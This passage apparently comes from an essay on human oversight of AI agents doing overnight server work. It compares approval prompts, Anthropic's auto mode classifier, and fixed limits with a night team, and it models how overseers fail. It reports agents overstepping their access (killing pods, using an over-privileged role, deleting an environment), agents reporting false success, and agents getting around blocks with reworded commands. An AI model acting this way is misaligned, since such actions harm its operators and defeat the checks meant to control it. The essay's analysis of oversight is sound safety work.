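It is much less certain that drills prepare people for a failure they have never seen. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training, but they did no better than the others on any of the three instrument failures. The researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse the same few familiar failures, so pilots learn to handle those rather than surprises in general.

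However, a comparison of seven pilots with nine could miss even a large benefit. If drills raised the share of people who handle an unfamiliar failure correctly from 50% to 75%, researchers would need about 58 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study also relied on the pilots' own descriptions of their training and did not assign it at random.

The company should therefore vary its drills and reserve some failures for testing. In one drill, the invoicing program might read the wrong database. In another, the agent might attach orders to the wrong customers and report success, with no alarm. Every few months, each engineer would have to handle, without the agent's help, a failure that the team had never rehearsed. The company would record whether her first action was safe and whether she found the cause. Ten engineers are too few to show whether the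 drills work, so companies with similar systems would have to pool their results.

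## Three ways to arrange the fallback, tested against every condition

Suppose the company lets one agent maintain its live servers from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. As in the earlier example, the agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 80 are irreversible. The company could have the engineer approve all 80. It could let an automated check decide and ask her only when the check and the agent get stuck. Or it could limit what the agent may do at night and staff a small team to answer the few remaining calls.

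Under any of these arrangements, the safety argument still holds only if the overseer is called in time, is paying attention, has enough time to respond, understands the situation, is free from other work, has the skill to take over, and has a control that works.

### Approving every consequential action

The main strength of this arrangement is that the agent waits for an answer before it acts. If the storage volume can sit untouched until morning, the engineer cannot answer too late, and a refusal is easy to enforce because nothing has started.

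However, handling 80 requests in eight hours, at five minutes each, would keep her busy for six hours and forty minutes, and by the queue formula each request would wait about 25 minutes. The company would need somebody awake at a desk all night. If she hurries to clear the queue, she may do no better than Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands.

An overseer cannot judge some commands from their text, however long she looks. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes a routine command to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes. Although the permission prompt would look the same in both cases, the command removes only the build files in one project, and the source code and its whole history in another.

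Their remedy, a system called Caper, runs each command in an isolated container, reports the command's effects to a language model, and restores the earlier state if the model rejects them. In a test of 102 tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside a tool, 7.8% still ended in harm, and Caper blocked 1% of the harmless versions. A similar report might help the engineer, because it is much easier to refuse a command described as "this deletes last quarter's invoices" than one shown only as a line of code.

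But Wu and colleagues tested the reports on a model, not on people, and Caper can undo only what happens inside the container. The migration involves a website, an invoicing program and two databases, so a trial run would need copies of all four.

### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's case for supporting overseers

Mitchell and colleagues agree that people often oversee agents badly, but they blame much of this on how companies build and use agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because prolonged use of AI weakens the attention, critical judgement and skill that oversight needs.

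Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could make agents worse. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and train on it. If tired engineers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make the next dangerous request harder to spot. They present this as a risk and have not measured it.

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty measures for developers and employers. Before a high-stakes approval, software could ask the engineer what evidence would change her mind. It could also show her related changes in one batch. Her employer could assign the review to someone who does not benefit from the work, and stop judging overseers by how much they approve. The employer could also track whether she still asks for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues warn that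 such tracking is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the metric without reviewing any better.

Breaks, rotations, audits and planted errors work even when her judgement is poor, because they do not depend on her noticing that she is tired. A question on the screen probably does depend on it, because a tired person can type any answer.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent acts, leaving the user to authorise a plan already under way. This difference is real, but their evidence of lasting harm is weaker, since it includes users' own accounts and a study of brain activity during essay writing, and the Norwegian trial found no measurable loss of skill among endoscopists.

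Mitchell and colleagues consider better explanations and logs necessary, but not the full solution that others expect. They point out that an explanation can be wrong or can lead the reader to settle on an opinion too early, and that no interface removes the fatigue of a long session. The experiments with a web-browsing agent support their view, because a better interface made people faster and more confident but not clearly more accurate.

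Mitchell and colleagues argue that the prospect of well-aligned agents doesn't make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has demonstrated such agents and because laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They also think that an agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always fail sometimes. They add that training on human preferences cannot be a complete solution if the people supplying those preferences are no longer judging carefully.

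Most of the measures Mitchell and colleagues recommend come from research on other kinds of automation, and they did not test the whole package on people overseeing agents. If a question about evidence adds one minute to each of the 80 requests, answering them fills the entire eight hours. Engineers have time for such questions only if they have far fewer decisions to make, and Mitchell and colleagues also recommend letting agents act without asking within set limits.

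### How auto mode blocks, retries and falls back

Auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code, shows in detail how software can make most of the decisions. According to Anthropic's current documentation, each action goes through these steps, with some exceptions:

1. The user's own rules apply first. They can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt, but auto mode sets aside permissions so broad that they would allow almost anything.
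2. The agent may read files, and edit those in its working folder, without a check.
3. A second model, the classifier, examines nearly everything else.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way.

In the design that Anthropic first described, the classifier works in two stages. A quick filter stops anything doubtful, and the classifier then reasons at greater length about whatever the filter stopped. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the second stage added, the classifier stopped only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones.

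The classifier does not receive the agent's explanations, so they cannot lead it to a bad decision. It also does not receive the output of the agent's tools, because an attacker could hide instructions there. It would therefore not have the file list showing that the storage volume holds invoices. It would probably still block the deletion, because its default rules cover the destruction of files that existed before the session, as well as migrations of live systems that the user has not specifically authorised.

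A single block does not stop the agent. The engineer gets a notification and can approve the action from a list. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking her for approval. If she approves the action, auto mode resumes. Users cannot change either number.

Three blocks in a row are a much clearer warning than twenty in total. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions at random, the chance that it would block any given three consecutive actions would be about one in 16 million. A run of three therefore suggests that the agent keeps trying something dangerous, or that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. Twenty wrong blocks would add up over about 5,000 checked actions, so a long session could trigger a call when nothing is wrong.

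In an unattended run, Claude may have nobody to ask. Anthropic's original design ended the process in that case, but according to the current documentation, the action stays blocked and Claude keeps working. This protects the storage volume but could harm the migration if the blocked action would have connected the invoicing program to the new database.

### Anthropic's case for automated checks

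Anthropic compares auto mode with how users actually behave, which is a fairer test than comparing it with an ideal reviewer. Many users turn the prompts off or approve nearly all of them. The classifier is available at all hours, is not subject to fatigue, and evaluates an action before it runs. If it blocks an action wrongly, the agent usually only has to try again.

Anthropic also describes serious mistakes inside the company that auto mode stopped. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (the units in which a cluster runs programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Another time, an employee asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. An engineer who was asleep would not have prevented either mistake.

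These are the developer's own examples, and the classifier can do much worse on vague instructions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous server-administration requests, and 81% of the dangerous actions got through. They attribute this result to a workload very different from ordinary use.

Anthropic advises personally reviewing high-stakes production changes. That advice applies to the most dangerous part of this agent's overnight work, so the company running the agent should not rely on auto mode alone.

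### Why the engineer receives the hardest cases

By the time Claude Code asks the engineer for approval, software has already dealt with the easy actions, and the agent has usually failed to find an acceptable alternative. Like Bainbridge's operator, she is left with the tasks that were too difficult to automate. She has also had little to do with the work for hours. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep going without asking clarifying questions, so she may not have heard about earlier doubts.

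The engineer's one advantage over the classifier is that she knows what she meant when she asked the agent to free some disk space, though she may still not know what is on the volume. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not by itself authorise overwriting the project's history.

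Her answer can also make the night less safe. She is prompted about an action that the check has refused, and she can either release it or leave it blocked. She does not get to review dangerous actions that the check has already allowed.

Suppose the agent attempts 100 dangerous actions and the check blocks 89, the rate in Anthropic's experiment. Suppose also, for illustration, that nine of the 89 lead to a prompt and the engineer approves them as readily as the testers did. About eight of the nine would then run, raising the number of dangerous actions carried out from 11 to 19. Leaving all nine blocked would be safer in this example, but it would also leave necessary actions undone whenever the check was wrong.

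Retries carry a risk too. If the agent tries three versions of a dangerous action, and each has an independent 89% chance of being blocked, there is a 30% chance that at least one gets through before the engineer hears about it. The real risk is probably lower, because a check that blocks one version will tend to block a similar one, and Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a block.

### Setting limits beforehand and staffing a team

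The company can make most of its decisions during the day, when people can consult one another. Its engineers might agree to let the agent copy data and prepare changes overnight, but not delete anything, contact customers or switch a live program to another database. Other work would wait until morning or go to a trained person on duty.

Nuro already does something similar with its research agents, which work overnight under auto mode and have finished code changes ready for people to review by morning. A company can therefore combine limits with automated checks.

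Auto mode enforces an instruction such as "wait until I review before deploying", but the classifier has to find it in the conversation every time, so the limit can disappear, as Yue's did. Anthropic instead recommends a written rule that forbids the action. An agent can sometimes achieve the same effect with a differently worded command, so it would be safer still to give the agent an account that cannot delete volumes and to keep other credentials out of its reach.

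Passi and Singh make the best case for organising oversight this way. An engineer cannot inspect a record the agent's builder never designed for people to read, and she cannot act on it if her employer gives her no time. They therefore want builders and deployers to share responsibility. Builders should let users select part of a result and see the steps behind it, and should explain what each control does. Deployers should decide who may halt an agent, cancel its credentials, demand a rerun or reject its output, and should make this part of those people's jobs. They should also insist on access to the relevant logs and an independent assessment after an incident, so that an investigation does not depend on the vendor's goodwill.

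Their laboratory fieldwork shows what people need to understand an agent, but gives little evidence of how well a night team would respond to an emergency.

A night team is also expensive. Keeping one person on duty for eight hours every night takes 2,920 hours a year, or $292,000 at $100 an hour. If the limits reduce escalations to two a week, that is about $2,800 per escalation. An engineer who sleeps near a phone would cost far less, and could probably still hold back the invoices with four hours' notice. The company needs someone awake only if both a failure could leave less time than it takes to wake a person and software cannot reach a safe state by itself.

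The team would get little practice from so few calls, so it should use quiet hours for drills. Limits also don't prevent mistakes in what the agent is allowed to do. An agent allowed to copy records can attach orders to the wrong customers without breaking any rule.

The table compares the arrangements. Its entries are judgements based on studies of separate conditions, not results from a direct comparison.

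| Condition | Approving each action | Automated checks | Limits and a night team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timely call | Good for listed actions, but can miss harm hidden in a tool | Misses whatever the check wrongly allows | Good for forbidden actions, but misses errors within the limits |
| Attention | Poor with 80 requests a night | Fewer prompts, but the engineer may be asleep | Good if someone is on duty and calls are rare |
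| Enough time | Good if the work can wait | Good for a blocked deletion, less so for a half-finished migration | Good if the limits keep the work in a safe state |
| Understanding | Poor from the command alone | Poor after hours away from the work | Better if the team knows the systems and gets a full message |
| Freedom from other work | Poor | Usually good | Good unless one fault causes many calls |
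| Skill | Practice in judging commands, but not in doing the work | Little practice of either | Depends on drills |
| Working control | A refusal prevents the action | A block prevents the action, but an approval releases it | Depends on tested powers to halt and undo |

### Multiplying the conditions

Human intervention prevents the harm only if every condition holds, so the chance of success is a product:

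P(success) = P(timely call) × P(attention, given the call) × P(enough time, given both) × …

Each factor is the chance that a condition holds in the cases where all the earlier ones did. If all seven factors were 0.9, a figure chosen for illustration, their product would be 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, so the arrangement would fail slightly more often than it succeeded.

If the agent can pause safely for as long as necessary, the factor for time becomes 1, and the other six give a chance of success of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. A pause can also raise other factors, because a person who has until morning can sleep, read the full record and finish other work. If the pause raised attention, understanding and freedom from other work to 0.98 each, again an invented figure, the chance of success would be about 0.69. If the pause were unsafe in one case in ten, that would fall to about 0.62.

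The product cannot be larger than its smallest factor. If the engineer approves 86% of dangerous commands, she prevents only 14% of them, even with a perfect alarm and a perfect stop button. A company should therefore find its weakest condition before it spends money on the others.

### When conditions fail together

A company would probably measure each condition separately and multiply the averages. This can give the wrong answer if several conditions depend on the same cause.

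Suppose the engineer is very tired one night in five. Her attention, understanding and skill are each good enough 97.5% of the time on a normal night and 60% on a tired one, and otherwise vary independently. Each is good enough 90% of the time on average, and multiplying those averages suggests that all three will be good enough together 73% of the time. The true figure is 78%, because the failures tend to fall on the same nights. But that is an average over all nights, and on a tired night all three are good enough only 22% of the time.

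Shared causes of failure do more damage when the company relies on a backup. Suppose it adds a second, equally good overseer who is tired on the same nights, and either one can prevent the harm. Both would fail about 13% of the time, whereas multiplying their average failure rates would give only about 5%. A backup in another time zone might be much more useful than a second person on the same shift.

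A difficult case can have the same effect. A migration that confuses the agent may also confuse the engineer, take her longer and require something she has never practised. Success in routine cases therefore does not reliably predict how dangerous ones will go.

The agent can also pass its own mistake on to the person who is supposed to catch it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) questions the usual assumption that experts who work with an agent still make the important decisions themselves. In the underlying experiment, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 professional analysts studied data with a coding agent and recommended a policy. For each of several decisions, the researchers randomly chose, without the analysts' knowledge, which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. On the four analytical decisions, the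 analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the experiment does not show that people would follow the agent if it recommended a dangerous deletion. But an engineer who reads the agent's recommendation first is clearly not an independent check on it, and she may not notice its influence. When the analysts justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

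### Blame for failures the overseer could not prevent

A company can benefit from a human overseer who fails to prevent anything, because it can blame that person. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who absorbs the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs a collision. They argue that many current arrangements risk putting users in this position.

Blame is disputed for a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times report that engineers had let Amazon's agent, Kiro, make some changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed user error and called the involvement of AI a coincidence. It said that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions. But according to The Decoder,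 a senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervention.

Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but no longer did by the time of a meeting about them. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. Even if user error caused the December outage, somebody gave the engineer those permissions, and somebody designed a system in which one person's error could have such a large effect.

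Approving each action exposes the engineer to the most blame, because it puts her name on 80 decisions a night, including some she had no way to judge. With automated checks she makes fewer decisions, but overriding a refusal will look reckless afterwards, even if the message misled her. Limits set during the day put more of the responsibility on people who had time to think and could say no. A night team would still be in a poor position if it needed a manager's permission to halt the agent.

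Sharing responsibility is also risky, because each party may leave the work to the others. A company can reduce this risk by naming someone to be responsible for each condition. Whoever set the alarm threshold is responsible for a missed call, whoever wrote the rota is responsible if the overseer is exhausted, and whoever assigned her twenty agents is responsible for her long queue. The builder is responsible for a stop button that does not work. If the engineer had a clear message, enough time, the right training and a working control, but approved the deletion without reading the message, the fault is largely hers.
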